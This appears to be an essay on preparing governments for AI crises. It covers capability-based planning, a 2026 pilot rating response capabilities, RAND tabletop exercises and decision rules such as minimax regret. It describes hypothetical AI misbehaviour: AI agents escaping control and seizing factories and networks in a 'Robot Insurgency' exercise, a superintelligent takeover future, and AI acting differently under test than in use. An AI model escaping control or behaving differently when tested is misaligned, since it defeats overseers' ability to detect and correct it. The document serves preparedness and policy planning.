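Analysts can easily produce too much detail, especially with AI to help them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios for a fairly simple system of controls. These proved "far too granular", so a language model then merged them into about 30. In one of the merged scenarios, an overseer stops checking an AI's work because it has performed well so far. This could apply to many systems, but it is still specific enough to suggest a remedy,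 such as checking a random sample however good the AI's record is.

A sensible rule is to split a pathway only where the difference would change a barrier, who owns it, or the response. Stealing a model and misusing a paid account should be separate branches because they call for different barriers. Attacks on water and electricity can share their first three stages, but they must separate when the service stops, because the response is tankers for water and generators for power. The attackers' nationality matters little to an engineer restarting a pump, but a foreign ministry would need a separate branch for it.

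Refining one pathway also takes time away from others. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a good policy for a government deciding which dangers to prepare for. But the water company already knows which danger it faces, so its engineers need specific details, such as which valve to turn.

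## From scenarios to capabilities, plans and exercises

A water company can build its plans around one pathway, but a government faces dozens and cannot maintain a separate staff, budget and rulebook for each. One alternative is *capability-based planning*, in which planners collect many scenarios, work out what the government would have to do in each, and give priority to the tasks that recur across them. The result is a list of *response capabilities*, the things a government or organisation must be able to do in a crisis. The term does not refer to the capabilities of AI models.

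A small invented example has four pathways and four response capabilities:

| Response capability | Attack on water supply | Escaped AI model | AI-assisted pandemic | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an AI model quickly to find out what it did | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Cut off a model's computing power | Useful | Useful | No | Useful |
| Deliver drinking water by tanker | Useful | No | No | No |
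| Produce a new vaccine | No | No | Useful | No |

A government that could fund only one of these might choose the first because it helps in every scenario, so the government wouldn't have to decide which catastrophe was most likely. But counting the scenarios in which a capability helps treats all needs as equal. There may be no substitute for a vaccine in a pandemic, but if a government couldn't examine the model behind an attack on a water company, it could still send water tankers. Planners therefore also need to record how much each capability would help and whether something else could replace it.

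### America's fifteen planning scenarios

The United States used this method nationwide after the attacks of 2001. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered a national policy on preparedness, and experts wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to support it. The scenarios included a nuclear bomb, an anthrax release, contaminated food, an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major cyberattack.

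The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) describes how officials then listed every task that someone might have to perform in these scenarios, nearly 4,800 in all. They used the most important tasks to derive 37 response capabilities, such as search and rescue, caring for a sudden surge of patients, and restoring power and water. Working groups then estimated how much of each capability the country would need, with instructions not to let their knowledge of existing resources limit their estimates.

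Each capability came with measures that someone could check during an exercise, which would have been much harder with a general goal like "improve evacuation." For example, officials should notify the public within 15 minutes of an order to take shelter, and should finish evacuating an area within 72 hours if there was advance warning of the disaster.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. The department explained that the country had less experience of terrorist attacks than of natural disasters, so scenarios had to make up for the missing experience. Kahn had recommended scenarios as artificial case histories for much the same reason.

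That is a good reason to write a scenario about terrorism, but it creates a problem when planners prioritize the needs that recur across scenarios. Four of the scenarios involved toxic chemicals, so the need to decontaminate victims would come up at least four times, while something needed only in a hurricane would come up once, however often hurricanes strike.

The bias seems to have affected spending more than the list itself. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 2005 that most preparedness capabilities applied to every kind of emergency, though preventing terrorist attacks required some specialised ones. Federal funding for emergency workers nevertheless emphasised terrorism. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), Bush had told the department in 2003 to help local services prepare for all hazards, but it agreed to shift its focus only in 2005, after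 those services complained.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast that summer. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, so a missing scenario doesn't explain the failures that followed. Officials had described the danger without making sure they could cope with it.

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a set of scenarios written in the mid-2000s was still shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Responsibility for such work can also lapse. In *Our Strategic National Risk Assessment Is Missing* (2018), the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility reported that even a lawsuit had not revealed which federal agency held the current version of a separate national risk assessment. AI changes much faster than hurricanes do, so AI scenarios with nobody responsible for them and no date for revision would become useless sooner.

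### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of capability-based planning for AI. They chose scenarios systematically to avoid the American bias, describing each of four classes of threat with three yes-or-no questions, or *axes*.

| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few have access to the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
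| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? | Do only a few have access to the AI? |
| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few have access to the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

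Three such questions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looked for one scenario for each. A biological scenario could therefore begin with an accident by an authorised researcher or a deliberate attack by someone not authorised to have the model. Four classes would give 32 scenarios if every combination were filled, but the team's library has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

Filling every combination makes it hard to include twelve versions of the same attack. But choosing the axes still requires judgement. None of the team's six axes concerns how much warning a government gets, which would matter a great deal to an emergency planner. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe, so the library leans towards extreme cases.

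The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each made up of an action and its target. "Contain" and "compute", for example, together mean cutting off computing power. The researchers rated a capability in a scenario by asking three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates, and giving two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
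- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it because nothing realistic could replace it?
- **Effectiveness:** Would it achieve almost nothing (1) or change the course of the crisis (3)?
- **Externalities:** Would using it cost only money and effort (1), or do severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger (3)?

The last two scores are separate because a measure can be both effective and damaging. Shutting down every data centre in a country might stop an escaped AI, but it would also cut hospitals off from their records. A combined score could make the shutdown look like a harmless, moderately effective measure.

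Timing also affects the ratings. The team divided each scenario into a series of moments and looked for the earliest one at which the need existed, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. Improvising a response is easier with more time, but waiting can make the response less effective or more harmful. The team therefore judged whether a capability was deployable at the last moment before delay made things worse.

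A planner can sort the ratings by different rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. Another counts only capabilities that have no substitute. Adding a rule takes little effort because planners can reuse the existing ratings.

### What the pilot found

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds, a government could start on both before its ministers agree on how much weight to give the worst cases.

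The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions met this standard in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a model already in use met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. Coordination seems to help almost everywhere but is seldom enough by itself.

"Mobilise institutions" may also rank high partly because it is worded so broadly that it applies to nearly any emergency, whereas containing a model in use applies only when there is a model to contain. Ranking capabilities by how many scenarios call for them favours those with vague descriptions.

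The loss-of-control results are more worrying. Some of these scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. In a scenario that needs 12, a government with 11 might be little better off than one with none. Even with all 12, if each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would all work only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²).

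This depends on whether all 12 capabilities are necessary. Deciding that is the same problem as choosing between an AND gate and an OR gate in a fault tree, and the researchers had no past loss-of-control emergency to learn from. If some capabilities could substitute for others, building them one at a time would be much more worthwhile.

Only one of the 13 capabilities seemed easy enough to improvise in most cases. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for power concentration, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The smaller gaps for biological threats and cyberattacks are plausible, since countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres.

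The ratings varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes. A ministry with a single plan for "loss of control" might therefore be prepared for one such scenario but not another, which supports planning for more specific pathways. None of the rated capabilities was indispensable in "Winning the AGI Race", a scenario of power concentration. The team suggests that the list might have a gap, or that emergency response might not be the right way to address the problem. If a company or country gained overwhelming power simply by being first, there might be no emergency to declare.

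The team also compared its library with the British government's five futures for 2030 and found that every scenario could happen in at least two of those futures. Most could not happen in Slow Burn, the future in which AI progress slows, so the resulting priorities rest partly on the assumption that AI will keep improving quickly.

All these results are provisional because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. A full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 entries. At five judgements per entry, each person rating the whole table would make up to 9,100 judgements. The researchers tried using language models as raters but say the models would first have to be checked against experts.

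The method still involves some weighting. If every scenario counts equally, adding two more cyberattack scenarios to the library raises the priority of everything that helps against cyberattacks. The table also shows only what a government would need, so it doesn't identify which capabilities the government already has.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap measures that would make sense even if many of the ratings were wrong. A government could name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check whether its officials have working relationships with the AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators they would have to call.

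### What governments have prepared

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, July 2024) examined how well American agencies could cope with three scenarios. In the first, an AI that speeds up AI research escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, a company releases a model for anyone to download, and users get around its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

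In all three scenarios, the American government had weaknesses in detecting the threat, alerting the right people and responding. AI company employees might be the first to notice a dangerous ability, but their company might not have to report it unless it turned up in a formal safety test. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why an AI that speeds up research was a national security problem. The federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk, although by then the country had a revised list of 32 core capabilities for emergencies in general.

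Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with AI company staff, a hotline whose operators could recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside the companies, and regular drills. They also argued that it is best to act early. Once a model's weights have been stolen or released, no government can take them back, so preparing for the second and third scenarios mostly means preventing them.

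Some of the missing reporting duties are now law. California, for example, has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026. But these reports are of little use unless the officials who receive them have the power to act. Mengesha and colleagues note that such laws presuppose an agency that can work out what happened, contain the damage and repair it.

RAND found similar gaps in preparations for loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments and developers had no agreed list of warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relied heavily on the developers' own tests, and an AI may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Firewalls and other standard defences might not contain an AI that had gained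 control of many resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to track large amounts of computing power and consider compulsory reporting.

Containment also has limits that rehearsal cannot remove. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack. A plan to shut down data centres suits only the costly cases. Backup systems that an AI cannot reach could help in both, if people survive to use them.

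Governments have begun to include AI in their general emergency planning, though rarely in much detail. China revised its national emergency response plan in February 2025 and added AI safety to the list of risks. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of scenario exercises that spring with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary and urges governments to assess the most difficult scenarios immediately. Listing AI as a risk and discussing scenarios for a day do not give governments the means to respond to an emergency.

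Britain has a suitable process but has not yet adapted it to AI. In 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, led a National Capabilities Assessment of all 23 national response capabilities. For the first time, it included *red-teaming*, in which a separate group looks for weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a long-term problem. They found no institution responsible for working out which capabilities AI crises would require across all departments.

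International help is even harder to improvise. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the London think tank Chatham House on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. In each case, countries built much of the network they needed while the crisis was under way. Governments could instead draft agreements in advance about what information to share after an AI incident and whom to call, leaving only the political decision to make when one occurs. Early drafting saves weeks of argument about wording and does not oblige anyone to sign.

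### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Exercises can show which capabilities people lack when they face a particular crisis. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations of AI crises. A typical exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. In the second turn, they receive news that usually makes the crisis worse.

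Notetakers record the questions that decisions depend on, the capabilities players want, and the *playbooks* (ready-made response plans) they wish someone had written. RAND then compares several runs of the same scenario.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted life across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

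The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

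Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down selected ones without shutting down all of them. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from abroad.

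By the second turn, the players wanted backup systems for services such as food, finance and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. In one run, they realised they might have no trustworthy way to communicate, because the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that all their other plans depended on. In the two runs that covered messages to the public, players disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

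These results are better evidence of which questions remain unanswered than of which capabilities to acquire. Players wanted a way to counterattack a rogue AI and suggested options as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons, but nobody showed that any of them would work. The organisers revealed who had carried out the attack, so the exercise did not test whether a real government could have found out. Across the four runs, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND plans later runs in which players have some of the capabilities that earlier players wanted. Comparing those runs with the first four would better show which capabilities change decisions.

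### What recurs across the exercises

Other RAND exercises started from very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs in which China begins a $200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within a year. An American company then says it has reached that level and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Both groups needed to know whether the companies' and governments' technical claims were true.

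*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus that AI had helped create was accidentally released and caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether restricting AI models would be more useful than focusing on the people most likely to misuse them.

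RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila to run three further exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an imaginary model whose developer the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers who acted against the developer would have to admit their own mistake and damage a company they had helped to build.

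In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The ministers lost most of the influence they had gained from their relationship with the first company. A ministry that had tested its plans in the British scenario Open Frontier would have met the same problem.

The officials had no agreed standard for when a series of cyberattacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also lacked a basic survey of how exposed their countries' essential services were, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. For warning the public, they found specific, practical advice to those most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence, a similar lesson to the one America had learned from its colour-coded terror alerts.

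In the Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and European exercises, governments needed to be able to assess an AI model quickly without relying entirely on its developer. A planner could reasonably give this ability high priority, since it would help with a rogue AI, a disputed claim of a breakthrough and a wave of cybercrime. But RAND wrote all three scenarios and put AI at the centre of each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

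Such an ability need not belong entirely to the state. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND exercises, argues that businesses and civil society can fill some of the gaps in government action. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise likewise thought the government might need to rely on AI companies for expertise. Relying on them would be quick, but it could bring back the dependence on developers that troubled the European officials.

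### From discussion to drills

Girven, who works on the series, describes the runs as evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty, though the evidence comes from two-hour discussions. Players can discover that nobody has the legal power to close a data centre, or that two ministries each expect the other to take charge. These discoveries are valuable and cost very little. But players can't find out by talking whether the closure would take ten minutes or two days.

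That takes a drill. The water company's engineers could run the pumps by hand for a night with the control system switched off, and the ministry could time how long it took to reach every hospital in the region. The 2007 American list makes such tests possible because it gives targets in minutes and hours. Drills are more expensive than discussions and cover fewer scenarios, so it makes sense to use discussions to find likely weak points and then test those physically. If the telephones fail in every scenario, for instance, the first drill should be run without them.

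A successful drill shows only how people perform under the conditions in which they practised. Engineers who have practised on a quiet night with a week's notice may do much worse if attackers strike during a storm. Someone also has to correct the faults the drill reveals and repeat it, or the exercise will produce only a report.

### Rehearsing the backlash

AI companies have been holding exercises too. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the political consequences of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

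According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. They assume Democrats would move fast to shut down AI. They also expect obstacles: many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on building data centres, and people can already download many capable models, which a company could not withdraw even if ordered to.

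Some of this work is in the public interest. Legislators may pass laws in a hurry after a disaster, and they will write better ones if they understand the technology. One proposal with support from both parties would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Explaining that difficulty before a crisis would be useful. But the companies have a strong commercial interest in which laws pass, and legislators who learn about AI only from them will probably hear less about the measures that would cost the companies most.

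The report does not show that companies neglect the emergency itself. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. OpenAI did not say whether the exercises include shutting down a model or helping a utility under attack, so outsiders can't judge how well prepared the company is. Anthropic declined to comment.

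Rehearsing for the backlash to an attack is very different from rehearsing the response to it. An AI developer's executives could spend months preparing for hearings in Congress without finding out whether anyone would answer an emergency call. If a water company calls at three in the morning because intruders have reached its pumps, the developer needs someone on duty who can check whether its model is involved, close the attackers' accounts without waiting for the chief executive, and give investigators useful records. The developer may also have to warn other utilities before the attackers reach them.

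In the European exercises, ministers had to depend on whatever information the developer chose to share, which suggests that governments should want to know what to expect from developers. In a joint drill, the developer's night staff and the water company's engineers would respond to the same attack and learn what they could expect from each other.

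## Choosing preparations when probabilities are unknown

Governments cannot pay for every possible preparation, which could include night staff at AI developers, stored drinking water and research on containing escaped models. A government that trusted its estimates of how likely each catastrophe is could spend the money where it would prevent the most harm, but ministers who cannot agree on those estimates need another way to choose.

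Suppose a government can afford only one of three equally expensive programmes. Cyber defence would protect hospitals and utilities from attack. Containment would give officials the means to find and shut down an escaped AI. General coordination would put one institution in charge of each kind of crisis and agree procedures with AI companies and other countries.

The government considers three futures. AI progress might slow, causing heavy losses for investors and harming the economy. Criminals might use AI to attack infrastructure. Or people might lose control of an AI. The losses in the table are invented figures, in billions of pounds.

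| Programme | Slow progress | Infrastructure attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence only | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Containment only | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| General coordination | 15 | 30 | 50 |

### Four decision rules

Let L(a, f) be the loss if the government chooses programme a and future f happens, and let p(f) be the probability of that future. The government could use any of four rules:

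- *Expected loss*: choose the programme with the lowest Σ p(f) L(a, f), which is the average loss weighted by probability.
- *Worst case*: find each programme's largest loss in any future, and choose the programme for which it is smallest.
- *Minimax regret*: subtract the lowest loss any programme achieves in a future from L(a, f) to get the regret. Find each programme's largest regret, and choose the programme for which it is smallest.
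- *Satisficing*: set a limit on the acceptable loss, and choose the programme that stays within it in the most futures.

Only the expected-loss rule uses probabilities. Minimax regret needs a second table, which shows how much each preparation's loss exceeds the lowest loss in the same scenario. In an attack, for example, cyber defence has the lowest loss, 10, so coordination, with a loss of 30, has a regret of 20.

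| Programme | Slow progress | Infrastructure attack | Loss of control | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence only | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Containment only | 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| General coordination | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A government using minimax regret would choose coordination. It would make the same choice under the worst-case rule, because the largest possible loss is 50 with coordination, 70 with containment and 90 with cyber defence. Coordination also has the lowest expected loss if the three futures are equally likely, at about 32 compared with 40 for each of the others.

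The programme that the satisficing rule favours depends on the limit. If the government can accept a loss of 50, coordination is acceptable in all three futures and the other programmes in only two. If it can accept only 25, cyber defence is acceptable in two futures and the others in one. Officials therefore need a basis for the limit, such as the largest loss the country could absorb without cutting essential services.

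In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of climate economics, Cai (2025) describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less conservative. One reason is that a loss nobody can prevent can set the worst case for every option. If losing control caused a loss of 90 whatever the government did, all three programmes would have the same worst case, and the rule would give no reason to prefer the one that works best in an attack. Under minimax regret, every programme would have zero regret in that future, so the government would choose based on the other two futures.

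### What one would have to believe

The government can also work backwards from the decision to the probabilities. Suppose the ministers agree on a 20 per cent chance of slow progress but on nothing else. If p is the probability of an attack, the probability of losing control is 0.8 − p. The expected losses are:

- Cyber defence: 0.2 × 20 + 10p + 90(0.8 − p) = 76 − 80p
- Containment: 0.2 × 20 + 70p + 30(0.8 − p) = 28 + 40p
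- Coordination: 0.2 × 15 + 30p + 50(0.8 − p) = 43 − 20p

Cyber defence has a lower expected loss than coordination only if p is above 55 per cent, and containment does only if p is below 25 per cent. A minister who wants to spend the money on cyber defence therefore has to believe that an attack is more than twice as likely as loss of control.

Ministers may find it much easier to discuss whether the probability of an attack is above the threshold where the best choice changes than to discuss the probability itself. If the threshold is 55 per cent, ministers who put the chance at 30, 40 and 50 per cent can stop arguing, because they should all choose coordination. If one says 40 and another says 70, their disagreement affects the choice, but they only have to settle whether the chance is above 55 per cent.

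The break-even point is only as reliable as the estimated losses. If coordination worked less well than expected and loss of control caused a loss of 70 instead of 50, cyber defence would be better whenever the chance of an attack was above 42.5 per cent. Ministers should also ask how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision.

### Testing a plan until it fails

Real plans face far more than three futures. In *robust decision making*, which Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, planners run a plan through many simulated futures and find those in which it fails. They write a scenario describing what those futures have in common, revise the plan, and test it again. They therefore derive scenarios from the plan's failures, whereas the British team wrote its five futures before it had a policy to test.

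The water company described earlier could do this on a small scale. It expected 0.2 break-ins a year, and failure rates of 25 per cent for removing intruders, 20 per cent for running the pumps by hand and 10 per cent for emergency deliveries. Suppose there might instead be two break-ins a year, and the failure rates might be 50, 60 and 50 per cent. Four numbers with two possible values each give 16 futures. The company counts its plan as a failure in any future where it would expect more than one disaster every 40 years.

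The plan fails in seven futures. In six of them, break-ins are frequent and the company does worse than expected at manual running, deliveries or both. In the seventh, break-ins are rare but all three barriers are weak. The first six can be grouped into a useful scenario in which break-ins are frequent and the company has at least one weak fallback. The plan still fails in this scenario even if the company removes intruders at the better of the two rates.

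The company could revise its plan by drilling its engineers until manual running fails at most 20 per cent of the time, even in bad conditions. The new plan fails in only four futures, all with frequent break-ins and poor deliveries. More pump drills would not be the best use of further spending, and the company should talk to the government about tankers.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method with a computer model of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One policy, "Safety Valve", set environmental targets for the next ten years but relaxed them if they became too expensive. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. A stricter policy, which enforced its targets whatever the cost, did best in those 51.

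The team then asked how likely the failures would have to be to justify the stricter policy. Let φ be how many times likelier each of the 51 futures is than each of the other 2,227. If a policy's average regret is R₁ in the 2,227 futures and R₂ in the 51, its expected regret is

(2,227R₁ + 51φR₂) / (2,227 + 51φ).

Safety Valve had the lower expected regret unless φ was nearly 10. At that value, the 51 futures would have a combined probability of about 18 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if every future were equally likely. People who disagreed about dozens of uncertain quantities could therefore concentrate on one judgement. But this was a demonstration with a simple model, and the team made no policy recommendations.

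### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people, according to *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), an environmental impact statement by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's largest dams. The agency and seven states put robust decision making to much more practical use in a study of the river published in 2012, with help from RAND. They simulated the river up to 2060 in 23,508 futures, which combined different river flows, demands for water and operating rules.

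The existing system was likely to fail the lower part of the basin if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take the danger seriously without trusting a climate model.

The study then tested four packages of measures, including water conservation, reuse and desalination. The simulated managers added measures only when reservoirs or recent river flows fell below set levels. In futures with declining supply, two of the packages were best at keeping Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, from falling critically low, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more emphasis on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but did less to protect the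 lake. No package was enough in every future, and the states went ahead with measures that seemed worthwhile in many of those futures.

The Bureau of Reclamation kept using the approach. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces the agency's interest in these methods to the 2012 study. In January 2026 the agency used them to compare possible rules for operating the reservoirs after 2026 because future river flow is deeply uncertain, as its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. The summary of its draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), warns that in critically dry futures even large and unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs.

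This record shows that a government can use the method for a major decision, but not that the river is in better condition than it would have been with ordinary forecasts. Simulations also can't determine which state should give up water.

### Plans that change course

The Colorado packages worked partly because managers could wait before paying for the most expensive measures. Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed a water management method that makes such waiting part of the plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), which describes the method, recommends that planners combine a long-term vision with short-term commitments and a framework for later decisions. They tested the method on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

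Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective, called an *adaptation tipping point*. They then list the measures that could replace that measure. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes drawing the result like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis. Each line represents a measure, and planners can switch to another line before the current one ends.

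Suppose a ministry relies on AI developers to close attackers' accounts, which stops working once attackers can download a good enough model. The ministry could prepare for this by creating a national team that helps companies remove intruders, which would take 12 months. It could also require every company to separate its pump controls from its office network, which would take 36 months. If attackers might be able to download such a model in 24 months, the ministry can wait up to a year before setting up the team. It is already a year late for the separation, so it should start that now and have the team ready to help companies until the separation is finished.

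The ministry doesn't need to know when the tipping point will come if a signpost gives enough warning. Decades of slowly rising water may give enough warning to build a sea wall. AI could give much less, since a developer can release a powerful model overnight. When a measure takes longer to prepare than the warning is likely to last, the ministry has to start before any sign appears.

In the loss table's example, the government might begin with coordination and add cyber defence or containment as it learned more. This would be better than any single row, provided the government could build the second programme in time.

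### How one extra future can change the choice

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but one extreme future can heavily influence the choice. Suppose an official adds a future in which a superintelligent AI tries to take over the world. The losses are enormous whatever the government does, though containment reduces them slightly.

| Programme | Loss in a takeover | Regret in a takeover | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
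|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence only | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Containment only | 900 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| General coordination | 980 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Containment now has the smallest maximum regret, although nothing has changed in the original three futures. This holds whether the probability of a takeover is one in ten or one in a million. Under expected loss, if the other three futures were equally likely, containment would be better than coordination only if the probability of a takeover were above about 9 per cent.

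Lempert and colleagues point out that Leonard Savage, the statistician whose work they draw on for minimax regret, recognised that the rule could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that people could manipulate it. An official who wanted the containment budget, for example, would have a strong reason to insist on including the extra future.

Extreme futures have a similar influence in climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and economy, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050. The policy that minimised expected losses, with all models treated as equally likely, reached it nearly thirty years later. The highest regrets came mostly from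 models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

The policy with the smallest average regret also reached full decarbonisation in 2050, which suggests that the early date does not depend only on the worst case. This is a little puzzling because, with a fixed list of options and equal weights, the option with the smallest average regret always has the smallest average loss too. Rennels and colleagues chose their regret-based policies from the 100 candidates but calculated the equal-weights policy separately, so some of the thirty-year difference may come from the list of candidates.

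Leaving out every extreme future would be a poor solution, since preventing such disasters is one of the main reasons to plan. The government could instead compare the options with and without the takeover scenario, and tell ministers that the best choice changes when the takeover's probability reaches about 9 per cent, so that they can debate whether it is more or less likely than that.

### Are the probabilities only hidden?

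Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, object that nobody can really choose without one. A government that picks coordination from the original table acts as if the probability of an attack were between 25 and 55 per cent, assuming a 20 per cent chance of slow progress. On this view, ministers have chosen the wrong programme unless they believe that estimate, in which case they might as well state it.

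On this view, refusing to state probabilities only hides them in the choice of scenarios. Suppose the government uses the satisficing rule with a limit of 30. Each programme is acceptable in two of the three futures, so they tie. If an official then splits "infrastructure attack" into attacks on water and attacks on electricity, with the same losses, cyber defence and coordination are acceptable in three of the four futures and containment in two, so containment now ranks lower only because the official divided the list differently.

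Large simulations have the same problem. Lempert and colleagues generated 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because they considered the population figures implausible, in effect giving those futures a probability of zero. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of the Colorado basin, points out that supposedly neutral simulations still assume a range for each uncertain factor and often assume the factors are independent. These assumptions can affect which policies seem most robust.

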